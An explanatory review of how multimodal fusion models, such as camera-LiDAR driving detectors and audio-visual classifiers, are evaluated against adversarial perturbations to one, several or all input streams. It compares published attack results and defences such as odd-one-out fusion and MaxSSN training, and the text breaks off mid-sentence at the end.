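# Single-source, budget-split and all-source adversaries in evaluating multimodal robustness

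## What does it mean to attack one, several or all inputs of a multimodal model?

A multimodal model makes a single prediction from more than one kind of data. A driving system may combine camera images with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light and returns a cloud of points in space. A sentiment classifier may combine a speaker's words with the sound of the voice and video of the face. Each kind of data is called an input stream, or modality.

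Developers add input streams mainly to improve accuracy, but many also expect a gain in reliability, because if one sensor fails, the others still carry the right information. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes this expectation and tests it against deliberate attacks. The attacker in such a test, usually a researcher running an optimisation program, alters the inputs within a fixed limit to cause mistakes. The resulting robustness score holds only for that attacker. For example, a detector might still find cars when the attacker alters only the camera image, but miss them when the attacker also alters the LiDAR points. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which streams the attacker could change and by how much.

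### How a model joins its inputs

A fusion model combines features from several input streams into one prediction. For k streams, x_1 to x_k, Yang and colleagues write a common design as

f(x) = h(g_1(x_1), …, g_k(x_k))

Each g_i is a feature extractor, a network that turns one stream into a list of numbers summarising its content. The network h joins those lists and produces the prediction.

A detector from *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) serves as a running example. It uses one camera and one LiDAR to draw boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers built two versions around YOLOv4, a network for finding objects in images. The early-fusion version converts the LiDAR point cloud into two image-like maps, stacks them on top of the red, green and blue channels, and feeds the five-channel result to a single network. The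 other version has a separate feature extractor for each sensor and combines the features only near the end, in the layers that draw the boxes.

Wang and colleagues call that second arrangement late fusion. Yang and colleagues use "mid-fusion" for joining features and "late fusion" for models that run a separate predictor on each stream and average the outputs. The finer naming is more useful because it distinguishes joining inputs (early fusion), features (mid-fusion) and outputs (late fusion).

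On unaltered driving scenes, both fusion versions of the car detector beat the single-sensor networks. Early fusion scored 0.361 and middle fusion 0.350 in mean average precision, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the predicted boxes match the true ones. The camera-only network scored 0.322 and the LiDAR-only network 0.238.

### Adversarial perturbations and how to find them

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a model give a wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed an image classifier's answer by altering each pixel by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They explained that tiny changes add up. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, shifting every input by ε in whichever direction raises the output increases the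 output by εmn. The total effect grows with n, which is very large for an image, even though no input moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness.

The attacker adds a perturbation δ_i to stream x_i, and its size, ‖δ_i‖, may not exceed the perturbation budget ε_i. The loss L measures how wrong the prediction is, given the correct answer y. In the car detector, Wang and colleagues measure size by the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ norm). When they generated attacks for training, they set the camera budget at 2 units of colour intensity and the LiDAR budget at 0.3 metres of displacement. They point out that the two units are not directly comparable, which makes it difficult to trade one budget against the other.

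Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the field its standard way of stating the problem. First fix S, the set of all perturbations the attacker may use, often called the feasible set. The attacker then looks for the member of S that maximises L(f(x + δ), y). The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Start from a random perturbation inside S.
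2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value the attacker may change. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Move each value a small step in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
4. If the result lies outside S, replace it with the nearest point inside. Under an ℓ∞ limit this just means clipping each change to between −ε_i and +ε_i.
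5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 (Yang and colleagues used ten rounds), then restart from other random points if time allows, and keep the most damaging result.

One full-sized step from the clean input, with no repetition, is the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in S, and the evidence that it usually gets close is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, without outliers. They took this to mean that gradient methods are unlikely to find perturbations with much higher loss, but conceded that isolated ones could exist. A score measured with PGD is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case score.

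Clean accuracy is the share of test examples a model gets right without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a stated attack. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, use a stricter measure that counts an example only if the model classifies both the clean and the attacked version correctly. The model therefore gets no credit when an attack happens to turn a wrong answer into a right one. For detectors, average precision replaces accuracy.

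The same formulation yields the most common defence, adversarial training. The developer attacks the training examples during training and adjusts the model to lower its loss on the attacked versions, so an inner maximisation over S sits inside an outer minimisation over the model's parameters. In an early trial on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. For a fusion model, the developer must also choose which streams to attack during training. Wang and colleagues trained separate versions of the car detector with attacks on the camera, on the LiDAR, and on both.

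### Three attackers

When a model has several streams, studies differ in their choice of S. The fraction ‖δ_i‖/ε_i is the share of stream i's budget that the attacker has used, and it is enough to define all three attackers.

The single-source adversary may change any one stream, up to its full budget, and has to leave the others clean:

S_single = the union, over i, of { δ : ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε_i, and δ_j = 0 for every j ≠ i }

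The budget-split adversary may change several streams, provided the fractions sum to at most one:

S_split = { δ : ‖δ_1‖/ε_1 + … + ‖δ_k‖/ε_k ≤ 1 }

The all-source adversary may change every stream at once, each up to its full budget:

S_all = { δ : ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε_i for every i }

With the budgets from the car detector, the three look like this:

| Attacker | Examples of the largest permitted attacks |
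|---|---|
| Single-source | Camera values shifted by 2 units, LiDAR clean; or LiDAR points shifted by 0.3 m, camera clean |
| Budget-split | Either of the above; or 1 unit and 0.15 m together; or 0.5 units and 0.225 m together |
| All-source | 2 units and 0.3 m together |

The three adversaries can be compared on a plot with the fraction of the camera budget used on the horizontal axis and the fraction of the LiDAR budget used on the vertical axis, each running from 0 to 1. The single-source adversary can reach only points on the two axes. The budget-split adversary can reach any point in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the all-source adversary can reach any point in the square.

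The picture already shows the nesting, and the proof takes two lines for any number of streams. A single-source perturbation has only one non-zero fraction, and that fraction is at most one, so the sum is at most one and the perturbation belongs to S_split. In a budget-split perturbation the fractions are never negative and sum to at most one, so each of them is at most one and the perturbation belongs to S_all. Doing nothing at all (δ = 0) belongs to every set. An example that survives every perturbation in a larger set therefore survives every perturbation in a smaller one, which gives

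clean accuracy ≥ single-source ≥ budget-split ≥ all-source

for the true worst-case accuracies of any one model at fixed budgets. The inequalities don't give the size of the drops, and some of them may be zero.

Published scores can violate this order because PGD searches imperfectly and the search gets harder as S grows. Any successful single-source attack is also a valid all-source attack under the same budgets. If a model scores higher under the all-source attack, it isn't safer against that attack, because the search missed perturbations that were available to it.

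Yang and colleagues, like many others, report a separate score for attacks on each stream. These scores can overstate robustness to the single-source adversary defined above, which chooses the stream separately for each example and can therefore push accuracy below any of them. If a detector were correct on 80% of examples under camera attacks and 70% under LiDAR attacks, its accuracy against an attacker free to choose between them could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, depending on how much the two sets of failures overlap.

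All three sets have precedents. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) considers two types of change to a single image, such as pixel noise and small rotations. It compares an adversary who picks one type for each image with an "affine" adversary who spends a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. These correspond to the single-source and budget-split adversaries, with streams in place of types of change. The paper proves that splitting does not help the attacker for linear classifiers and two kinds of bounded noise, but it can help when noise is combined with rotation. For separate streams, whether splitting helps depends on how the loss responds to each stream.

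Recent work on all-source attackers measures their budgets in different units. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) limits the number of altered elements, allowing up to r_1 changed pixels in a camera image and, at the same time, up to r_2 in a LiDAR depth image. *Band Together* (2026) studies attacks that promote items to users. The attacker alters image and text embeddings (the numerical summaries a model computes from each input), with a separate budget ε for each.

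### Why an equal split is a different test

Some evaluations replace the budget-split adversary with a simpler one that attacks every stream at once, with each limit ε_i reduced to ε_i/k. In the car detector, this would allow at most 1 unit of colour intensity and 0.15 metres. On the drawing, these attacks form a small square with its far corner on the sloping edge of the triangle. Every point in the square is an allowed budget-split attack, but the square excludes the strongest single-source attacks, which use the full limit on one stream. The inequalities above don't determine how an equal split compares with a single-source attack. If the detector depends heavily on the camera, a colour change of 2 units may do far more harm than a change of 1 unit plus a LiDAR shift that barely matters. Measured robustness will then be higher under the attack on "all inputs".

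Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that the way the budget is divided matters. They limit the perturbation of stream m to w_m·ε_m, where the weights w_m sum to one, and compare standard PGD with a version that shifts budget towards the streams where a first-order estimate predicts more damage. On CMU-MOSEI, a sentiment dataset with text, audio and video, one adversarially trained model had 61.73% robust accuracy under standard PGD and 53.63% under the reallocated attack. Both attacks perturb extracted features rather than raw recordings, so they do not translate directly into changes to a microphone signal or a video. The reallocated attack also doesn't cover the single-source set, because the smoothing formula that sets its weights, at the smoothing level used in the experiments, gives no stream out of three more than about 79% of its full budget.

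### Reach and knowledge

The feasible set describes what an attacker can change. It does not specify what the defender knows about the attack or what the attacker knows about the model, and discussions of robustness often conflate these.

A single-source adversary changes one input stream, and the model isn't told which. To measure how much this matters, Yang and colleagues compared their defence, which must identify the stream to exclude, with an "oracle" model trained and tested without the attacked stream, as if it had already been correctly identified. When the camera image was attacked on the KITTI driving dataset, the oracle reached an average precision of 90.4 out of 100 for cars, and their defence reached 85.1. The attacker could alter the same single stream in both cases. Their defence still relies on knowing that at most one stream is altered. Its detection component chooses among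 "stream i is altered", for each i, and "nothing is altered", with no option for two altered streams.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides standard terms for describing attackers. It lists capabilities, such as control over the data a deployed model receives, separately from knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture, training data and any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall between the two, for instance knowing the architecture but not the learned parameters. PGD as described above needs the model's gradients, so it is a white-box method. A black-box attacker can still run it on a substitute model, but the perturbation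 may not transfer to the target model.

An attacker's knowledge of the model can by itself change a robustness score substantially. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against black-box transfer attacks. A white-box attacker confined to the car detector's camera could therefore do more damage than a black-box attacker who can alter both sensors. This is consistent with the nesting of the three sets, which compares only worst cases, because a black-box attacker may never find the worst case. An attacker with both limited knowledge and limited reach can still succeed. Yang and colleagues found that attacks computed on a model of one stream alone also defeated standard fusion models, even though the attacker didn't know how the model joined its streams or what the other streams contained.

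## Why do many studies attack only one input, and what have they found?

Many researchers test multimodal models only against the single-source adversary. Ordinary fusion models have done very badly even on this test. Some defences do much better, but it is mostly unknown whether they would also work against an attacker who can alter several inputs.

### The case for altering one stream at a time

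Separate sensors seldom fail together. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car at night, when the camera works poorly but LiDAR and radar work as usual. Each input stream may also have its own sensing device, and a physical attack on one device need not affect the others. Yang and colleagues make a similar argument, particularly for sensors that are not physically coupled.

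If only one stream is altered, the others often contain enough information for a correct answer. Yang and colleagues measured this by training models on every combination of their streams. On KITTI, a model with a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a stereo depth map reached an average precision of 93.5 out of 100 for cars. Models with two of those streams reached 90.4 to 93.2, so a system that could ignore the altered stream would lose about three points at most. The streams overlap less on EPIC-Kitchens, a set of first-person videos of people working in kitchens. A three-stream model identified 30.2% of actions correctly there, while two-stream models identified 21.9% to 25.6%.

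Attacking one stream at a time also shows which stream a model relies on, which attacking all of them at once can't do. Zhang and colleagues ran PGD on single streams of HighMMT, a model designed to accept many kinds of data, and set each budget to the same fraction of the size of that stream's features. Robustness varied considerably with the stream attacked. The ranking of streams depends partly on this scaling rule, but a developer can still use it to decide which stream to examine first.

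Finally, failing this test is conclusive, because the budget-split and all-source adversaries can use the same attacks.

### Why redundancy doesn't protect a model automatically

Kim and Ghosh used a small linear model to ask whether a second source makes a system robust without further effort. The target y depends on three pieces of information:

y = β_1·z_1 + β_2·z_2 + β_3·z_3

Only source 1 contains z_1, only source 2 contains z_2, and both contain z_3. In a car, z_1 could be colour, z_2 depth, and z_3 the features that mark something as an object.

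The fusion model puts weight g_1 on source 1's copy of z_3 and weight g_2 on source 2's copy. On clean data the copies are identical, so the model makes no errors as long as g_1 + g_2 = β_3. Clean accuracy therefore gives no information about how the model divides the shared weight. The division matters as soon as one source is corrupted. If random noise of variance σ² hits every component of source i, the expected squared error is

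σ²(‖β_i‖² + ‖g_i‖²)

Independent noise in both sources produces the sum of the two errors.

Kim and Ghosh proposed a training loss called MaxSSN, for "maximum single source noise". It corrupts each source alone and keeps the largest resulting loss:

L_MaxSSN = max over i of L(y, f(x_1, …, x_i + ε_i, …, x_k))

A numerical example shows what this does. Suppose β_1 = 1, β_2 = 7 and β_3 = 10. The formulas then give these errors, in multiples of σ²:

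| Shared weight (g_1, g_2) | Noise in source 1 | Noise in source 2 | Noise in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 2 | 130 | 132 |
| 5 and 5 | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| 7.4 and 2.6 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 111.5 |

All three models make no errors on clean data. The model that takes most of its shared information from source 2 does very badly when source 2 is noisy. An even split, which standard least squares would also produce, gives the lowest error when both sources are noisy. Minimising MaxSSN shifts weight towards source 1 until the two single-source errors are equal, because source 2 already matters more through its private information. This cuts the worst single-source error from 74 to 55.8 but raises the error under noise in both sources from 100 to 111.5. So even in a linear system, the model that is most robust to noise in one source can be less robust to noise in both. This conflict disappears when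 β_1 and β_2 are equal in size, since the even split then minimises both errors.

An appendix repeats the analysis for a deliberate attack, a single FGSM step against a linear classifier. In the same numerical example, attacking both sources shifts the classifier's score by 18ε however the shared weight is divided, as long as neither part is negative. The worst single-source attack shifts it by between 9ε (weights of 8 and 2) and 17ε (weights of 0 and 10). Kim and Ghosh conclude that, when neither source's private information dominates, training against attacks on both sources can also give the best protection against attacks on one. Such training does not guarantee that protection, because all of these divisions satisfy the two-source objective equally well, so the objective does not favor the division that best resists single-source attacks.

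Their experiments used noise and missing data, not deliberate attacks. They tested AVOD, a detector that locates cars in three dimensions from camera images and LiDAR. They corrupted its inputs with strong Gaussian noise or by downsampling, which kept only 16 of the LiDAR's 64 lasers and deleted three of every four lines of the image. During training they alternated clean and corrupted batches. For each corrupted batch, the algorithm corrupted one source at a time, computed the loss for each, and updated the model using the larger loss.

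On KITTI cars of moderate difficulty, noise in the more sensitive source cut the original detector's average precision from 72.74 to 41.84. Training with noise in both sources at once raised the noisy score to 52.72, and MaxSSN training raised it to 62.14. Both methods lowered the score on clean data by about six points. The MaxSSN model also scored higher when both sources were noisy, 55.41 to 47.71, which the linear analysis would not predict. Kim and Ghosh suspect this was due to the fusion step, which averaged the two sets of features. When they replaced it with a layer that learns which features to mix, the model trained on noise in both sources scored higher on the same test, 63.47 to 55.74.

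Kim and Ghosh did not test whether these gains carry over to an attacker who searches for a model's weak points. They may not, because neither kind of corruption is chosen to target those weak points.

### What deliberate attacks did to ordinary fusion

*Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (2020), an early example, used FGSM and PGD to attack MFNet, a network that combines colour and thermal images. It attacked the colour image alone, the thermal image alone, and both together. The network was vulnerable even when the attack changed only one image.

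Yang and colleagues used three input streams so that clean streams always outnumbered the altered one. With only two, an attacker who alters one controls half the evidence. Their EPIC-Kitchens model receives video frames, optical flow (a map of how each part of the picture moves between frames) and a spectrogram of the sound. It predicts one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns, and an action counts as correct only if both are right. The attacker runs ten steps of PGD on one stream, with a budget of 8/256 for frames and flow and 0.8 for the spectrogram.

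The simplest fusion method, concatenation, places the three lists of features end to end and passes them to the final layers. Its action accuracy fell from 30.2% to 0.0%, whichever stream was attacked. The correct action was among the model's top five predictions for at most 4.0% of clips, down from 60.8% without an attack. Sound is the least informative of the three streams (a model that uses sound alone correctly identifies 12.1% of actions), yet altering only the sound still reduced accuracy to zero when the video and motion were clean.

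Averaging the outputs of three separate networks didn't help either, and action accuracy fell from 27.6% to 0.0%. An average doesn't limit how much one network can shift the result. If two clean networks each score the right answer 4 points above a wrong one, and the attacked network scores that wrong answer 20 points above the right one, the wrong answer has the higher average.

On KITTI, the concatenation model scored 93.5 for cars without an attack. Its score fell to 14.3 when only the camera image was attacked, 1.58 when only the LiDAR depth map was, and 3.57 when only the stereo depth map was. Sentiment analysis, the study's third task, also showed large drops. A stronger adversary could do little further damage to models like these. On EPIC-Kitchens it could do none, because attacking one stream already reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

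Sometimes the clean inputs do outweigh the attacked one. In a side experiment on UCF-101, another collection of action videos, Yang and colleagues treated two to five frames of a clip as separate inputs and attacked one of them. A network that processed each frame separately and averaged the outputs kept 46.9% accuracy with two frames and 67.0% with five, against 72.4% and 73.5% without an attack. A network that joined the frames at the start kept only 16.3% and 22.5%. They explain that early joining lets the altered input influence how the network processes the clean ones. They don't say why averaging worked here and failed on EPIC-Kitchens. One plausible reason is that frames from one clip are nearly identical, whereas sound and motion often carry different information.

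### A defence that looks for the odd one out

Yang and colleagues then built a defence around the single-source assumption. It leaves the feature extractors as they are and replaces the fusion step:

1. A small "odd-one-out" network compares the features from all k streams. It outputs k+1 probabilities, one for "stream i is altered" for each i and one for "nothing is altered".
2. The model computes k+1 fused versions of the features. One version uses every stream, and each of the others omits a different stream.
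3. The model averages these versions, using the probabilities as weights. If the network is confident that the sound is altered, the version without sound dominates.

In training, the developer attacks each stream in turn with PGD and updates the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers on both the clean and the attacked inputs. On KITTI, these parts make up about 3.3% of the model's parameters, so training them takes much less compute than adversarially training the whole network. The difference is smaller on EPIC-Kitchens, where the fusion network is larger than the extractors.

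The test attacks are adaptive. PGD follows gradients through the entire defended model, so it can corrupt the features, mislead the odd-one-out network, or both. The table gives action accuracy in per cent for EPIC-Kitchens and average precision for KITTI cars. "Gating" is an earlier type of defence that learns how much weight to give each stream. Yang and colleagues retrained it on single-source attacks. The oracle never receives the attacked stream.

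| Attacked stream | Concatenation | Gating | Odd-one-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EPIC-Kitchens:** none | 30.2 | 30.6 | 31.4 | – |
| Video frames | 0.0 | 6.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Motion | 0.0 | 14.3 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Sound | 0.0 | 7.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| **KITTI cars:** none | 93.5 | 89.4 | 90.6 | – |
| Camera image | 14.3 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| LiDAR depth | 1.58 | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Stereo depth | 3.57 | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |

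The odd-one-out defence recovers most of the performance available from the clean streams, and it comes closer to the oracle on KITTI, where the streams are more redundant. The odd-one-out network identified the altered stream in at least 93.5% of KITTI cases. On EPIC-Kitchens, it did so in 73.4% of cases for video frames, 88.6% for motion and 84.7% for sound, where guessing would give 25%. When Yang and colleagues substituted a random odd-one-out network, action accuracy under attack fell back to 0.0% for every stream. Having several fused versions therefore gives no protection unless the network can identify the altered stream.

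These scores depend heavily on whether the attacker knows the defence. When video attacks were computed on a model that sees only video, action accuracy was 22.7% with gating and 24.5% with the odd-one-out defence, so the two looked almost equally good. When PGD attacks were computed on the defended models, accuracy was 6.2% with gating and 16.8% with the odd-one-out defence.

The scores for the defence are less certain than the zeros for concatenation, which a stronger attack could not change. Ten steps of PGD is a fairly light search, and a longer one could find attacks that these tests missed. Each score also assumes that the attacker picks one stream for the whole test set. An attacker who chose a stream separately for each clip could lower the score but not raise it.

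Two of the three streams in each of these benchmarks come from cameras, since optical flow is calculated from video frames and the stereo depth map from a pair of camera images. An attacker who altered the scene in front of the cameras would probably change both streams, which is the coupled case that Yang and colleagues set aside. Their experiments instead alter one stream digitally after the software has computed all three. This is a legitimate test of the fusion step, but it gives weaker support to the claim that real sensors fail separately.

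### What happens if two streams are altered?

Adding an output for two altered streams would not fully solve the problem, because each fused version omits at most one stream. If an attacker alters both the sound and the motion, every version includes at least one altered stream, so even a perfect detector would have no clean combination to choose. With three streams, the model would need seven versions instead of four to cover every case in which at least one stream stays clean.

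Adding the missing versions might not be enough. The odd-one-out network finds the stream that disagrees with the rest. If two altered streams agreed on a wrong answer, the remaining clean stream would look like the odd one. Models with only two streams have a similar problem, because when a camera and a LiDAR disagree, the disagreement alone isn't enough to determine which to distrust. Yang and colleagues limit their claims to digital attacks on one stream in models with at least three. They leave attacks on several streams to future work, which they expect would require scaling up both the fusion method and its training.

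Searches found no later test of this defence against two or three altered streams, although they did not cover every paper that cites it. Its robustness to budget-split and all-source adversaries should therefore be treated as unknown. The design gives good reason to expect large losses when an attacker can use the full budget on each of two streams. The effect of dividing one budget between them is harder to predict, because each alteration would be weaker but the detector was not trained on that situation.

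### How common is the restriction now?

Nobody seems to have counted how many recent papers attack only one stream, so the best evidence is what researchers say about their own field. Zhang and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that attacks on multimodal models often target a single stream chosen in advance or target all streams indiscriminately. Attacking only one stream appears to be even more common in physical attacks. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports that most physical attacks in its area address only visible light or only heat, and presents clothing designed to fool both kinds of camera.

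The clothing paper also claims that single-stream physical attacks therefore can't fool multimodal detectors. This seems to conflict with the digital results, in which altering one stream was enough. Part of the reason may be that a digital attacker can adjust every pixel in the image, while a printed pattern covers only one object and has to work from many angles.

Defence research still relies heavily on the idea that some input stream will remain trustworthy. *SIFT-Graph* (2025) tests a multimodal defence against attacks on images, and argues that complementary signals can make up for a compromised one. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) says that defences for systems with several kinds of perception exploit redundancy between streams and check that the streams are consistent. MMCert, by Wang and colleagues, is an exception because it has a mathematical guarantee against all-source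 attacks.

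## How much worse are the results when every input is attacked?

In published experiments, attacking every stream instead of one lowers accuracy further, by anywhere from almost nothing to about 30 percentage points. Some of that variation reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from how researchers set the budgets.

### How large budgets hide the difference

An early direct comparison comes from *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (Tian and Xu, 2021). The model takes six seconds of sound and one video frame from the middle of the clip, concatenates their features, and names the event.

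On MIT-MUSIC, a collection of instrument solos, the model classified the instrument correctly in 88.46% of the test videos. The test set has only 104 videos, so each one makes up almost one percentage point of the accuracy. The table shows the accuracy remaining under three attacks, in per cent. MIM, the momentum iterative method, is a variant of PGD in which each step keeps some of the direction of earlier steps.

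| Attack | Audio only | Video only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50.00 | 25.00 | 15.38 |
| PGD | 13.46 | 1.92 | 0.00 |
| MIM | 6.73 | 1.92 | 0.00 |

Under FGSM, the joint attack does more damage than the video attack, leaving 16 correct answers instead of 26. Under PGD, the video attack leaves two correct answers and the joint attack leaves none. Because the joint attack could remove at most those two, the small difference under PGD doesn't show that altering the sound adds little.

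To compare how much damage the attackers do, an evaluator needs budgets small enough that the model still gets many answers right under the strongest single-stream attack. A curve of accuracy against budget is better, because it shows where accuracy stops falling under each attack. Tian and Xu plotted such curves, using the same ε for both streams in the joint attack, although the same ε doesn't mean equally large changes to a sound and an image.

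The budgets also need to match across the columns, and in the table above they probably don't. A later table in the same paper gives ε = 0.06 for both streams, and FGSM there leaves 51.92% for audio, 45.19% for video and 15.38% for both. The joint score is the same as in the earlier table, but the video score is 20 points higher. Similarly, on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of clips of human activities, the two tables give 15.08% and 26.35% for video, but each gives about 8% for both streams.

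The likely explanation is that the single-stream attacks in the first table had a larger budget than the joint attack allowed each stream. If so, the first table understates how much more damage the all-source adversary does. With ε at 0.06 throughout, altering the sound as well as the video lowered the model's score by another 30 points rather than 10.

Tian and Xu also report results for PGD attacks at ε = 0.06 on AVE, a dataset with 28 kinds of event. Accuracy was 70.40% with no attack, 20.15% when only audio was attacked, 11.44% when only video was attacked and 1.99% when both were. The joint attack therefore removed most of the accuracy that remained after the video attack.

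### What a second stream adds to an attack

Two other studies used PGD to run the same comparison on other models. *Push-Pull* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attacked TalkNet, which uses the sound and a video of a person's face to decide whether that person is speaking. *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022) attacked two versions of a mid-fusion model, one trained on Kinetics-Sounds and the other on AudioSet, a collection of about two million YouTube clips labelled with 527 kinds of sound event. Mean average precision (mAP) here measures how consistently a model scores true labels above false ones. All figures are percentages.

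| Model and measure | No attack | Audio only | Video only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TalkNet, mAP | 100 | 99 | 77 | 65.2 |
| AudioSet, mAP | 42.7 | 31.0 | 33.9 | 18.2 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, accuracy | 86.5 | 85.6 | 6.6 | 5.0 |

Altering only the sound lowered TalkNet's score by one point, but altering the sound and video together lowered it by 12 points more than altering the video alone. On AudioSet, attacking each stream separately lowered the score by 11.7 and 8.8 points, a total of 20.5, while the joint attack lowered it by 24.5. A developer therefore can't estimate the damage from a joint attack by adding up the single-stream losses, and altering a stream that does little damage on its own may still make a joint attack worse.

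One plausible reason is that a clean stream partly makes up for an altered one, and a joint attack removes that help. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, found signs of this by blanking out random moments of Kinetics-Sounds clips, without an adversarial attack. Blanking the same moments in sound and video hurt accuracy more than blanking different moments, which left one stream able to cover the gap in the other.

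The Kinetics-Sounds row in the table is weak evidence against this, because the video attack alone left little accuracy for the joint attack to remove. The video attack cut accuracy to 6.6%, and the joint attack lowered it by only 1.6 points more, but random guessing among 34 classes would give about 3%. Li and colleagues conclude that video determines this model's robustness. The single-stream scores support that at the budget they used, but the joint score can't show how much attacking the sound too would add at a smaller one.

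Chen and colleagues tested 450 clips that TalkNet had classified correctly, so its score starts at 100. They set the visual budget at 1,000 times the audio budget because the largest changes that people fail to notice in video and in audio differ greatly in numerical size. A different ratio could have made the audio attack look stronger. In a second experiment, with the same budgets but a different selection of clips, the joint attack left the undefended model at 47.79% instead of 65.2%. That difference is larger than the gap between the video attack and the joint attack, so single-stream and joint scores are safe to compare only on the same examples.

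Li and colleagues describe the attack budget ambiguously. Their stated constraint gives each stream its own limit of 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm, which measures the overall size of a perturbation rather than its largest single change. But their update formula appears to apply one limit to both perturbations together. If their code followed the formula, a true all-source attack, with the full limit for each stream, would lower the joint scores further.

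These studies also show that a second stream doesn't reliably protect a model from an attacker who can alter both. On AudioSet, adding video to an audio model raised clean mAP from 38.3 to 42.7, but with every input attacked, the two models scored 18.3 and 18.2. On MIT-MUSIC, Tian and Xu measured 15.38% for the fusion model under the joint FGSM attack and 11.54% for a video-only model under a video attack. On Kinetics-Sounds the order reversed, with 8.09% for fusion and 18.72% for video alone.

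### Can a joint attack change which model looks best?

Tian and Xu trained the MIT-MUSIC model with five ways of joining its sound and visual features and attacked each version with FGSM. The concatenation results match those of the undefended model at ε = 0.06, so the whole comparison appears to use that budget. Summing adds the two feature lists number by number. The gated versions first use each stream's features to scale the other's, then sum or concatenate the results. FiLM uses the sound features to rescale and shift the visual ones.

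| Fusion method | No attack | Audio only | Video only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| Gated concatenation | 89.42 | 45.19 | 43.27 | 13.46 |
| Gated sum | 89.42 | 33.65 | 44.23 | 4.81 |
| Sum | 88.46 | 35.58 | 45.19 | 3.85 |
| FiLM | 83.65 | 28.85 | 39.42 | 3.85 |

Summing and concatenation tie under the video attack, but under the joint attack concatenation still gets 16 videos right and summing gets four. An evaluator who attacked only the video would miss this difference, though the audio attack reveals it. Ranking the five methods by the lower of their two single-stream scores gives the same order as the joint attack, except that summing and gated summing swap places over a difference of one video.

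Tian and Xu suggest that more interaction between the streams during fusion weakens the model. Gated concatenation fits that explanation poorly, because it involves more interaction than plain summing but scored much higher. The two better methods both keep the features in separate lists. Their advantage may disappear under a stronger attack, since MIM on both streams reduced even the concatenation model to 0.00%.

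Attacking only one input can also make a fusion design look more robust for a reason that would not hold if every input were attacked. *Audio-Visual Event Recognition Through the Lens of Adversary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) altered only the sound in AudioSet clips. Under this attack, late fusion had an mAP of 0.27 and early fusion 0.07. The attack could not affect the late-fusion model's video predictor, but altering the video as well would affect both predictors.

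The defence experiments by Tian and Xu contain a larger change of ranking. They used FGSM at ε = 0.06 on MIT-MUSIC again:

| Model | No attack | Audio only | Video only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| MaxSim | 89.42 | 52.88 | 45.19 | 31.73 |
| PCL | 83.65 | 81.73 | 37.50 | 36.54 |
| Tian and Xu's defence | 90.38 | 73.08 | 53.85 | 42.31 |
| Video-only model | 81.73 | 81.73 | 11.54 | 11.54 |

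MaxSim trains the model to produce similar features for the sound and the image of the same clip. PCL (prototype conformity loss) is a defence from image classification that draws examples of the same class together and separates the classes. Tian and Xu's defence trains the audio and visual features to differ, the opposite of MaxSim. It also replaces each list of features with a reconstruction built from clean training examples.

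MaxSim doubles the undefended model's accuracy under the joint attack, although the two score almost identically on the single-stream tests. PCL's lower single-stream score is 37.50%, compared with 45.19% for the undefended model, but under the joint attack PCL scores 36.54% and the undefended model 15.38%. Ranking models by their worst single-stream score would therefore put the undefended model above PCL, the reverse of their order under the joint attack.

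The reversal depends on the attack, however. Under MIM, PCL's lower single-stream score is 17.31%, slightly better than the undefended model's 16.35%, and MaxSim's benefit also appears in the single-stream scores.

### The model that ignores one of its inputs

PCL seems to score high under audio attacks because it makes little use of sound. Its accuracy hardly changes when the attacker alters the sound, whether the video is clean (83.65% to 81.73%) or altered (37.50% to 36.54%). Tian and Xu call this a shortcut. A model that ignores a stream can look robust to attacks on it, but it loses whatever that stream would contribute on clean data.

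Averaging the attack scores rewards this. Tian and Xu define

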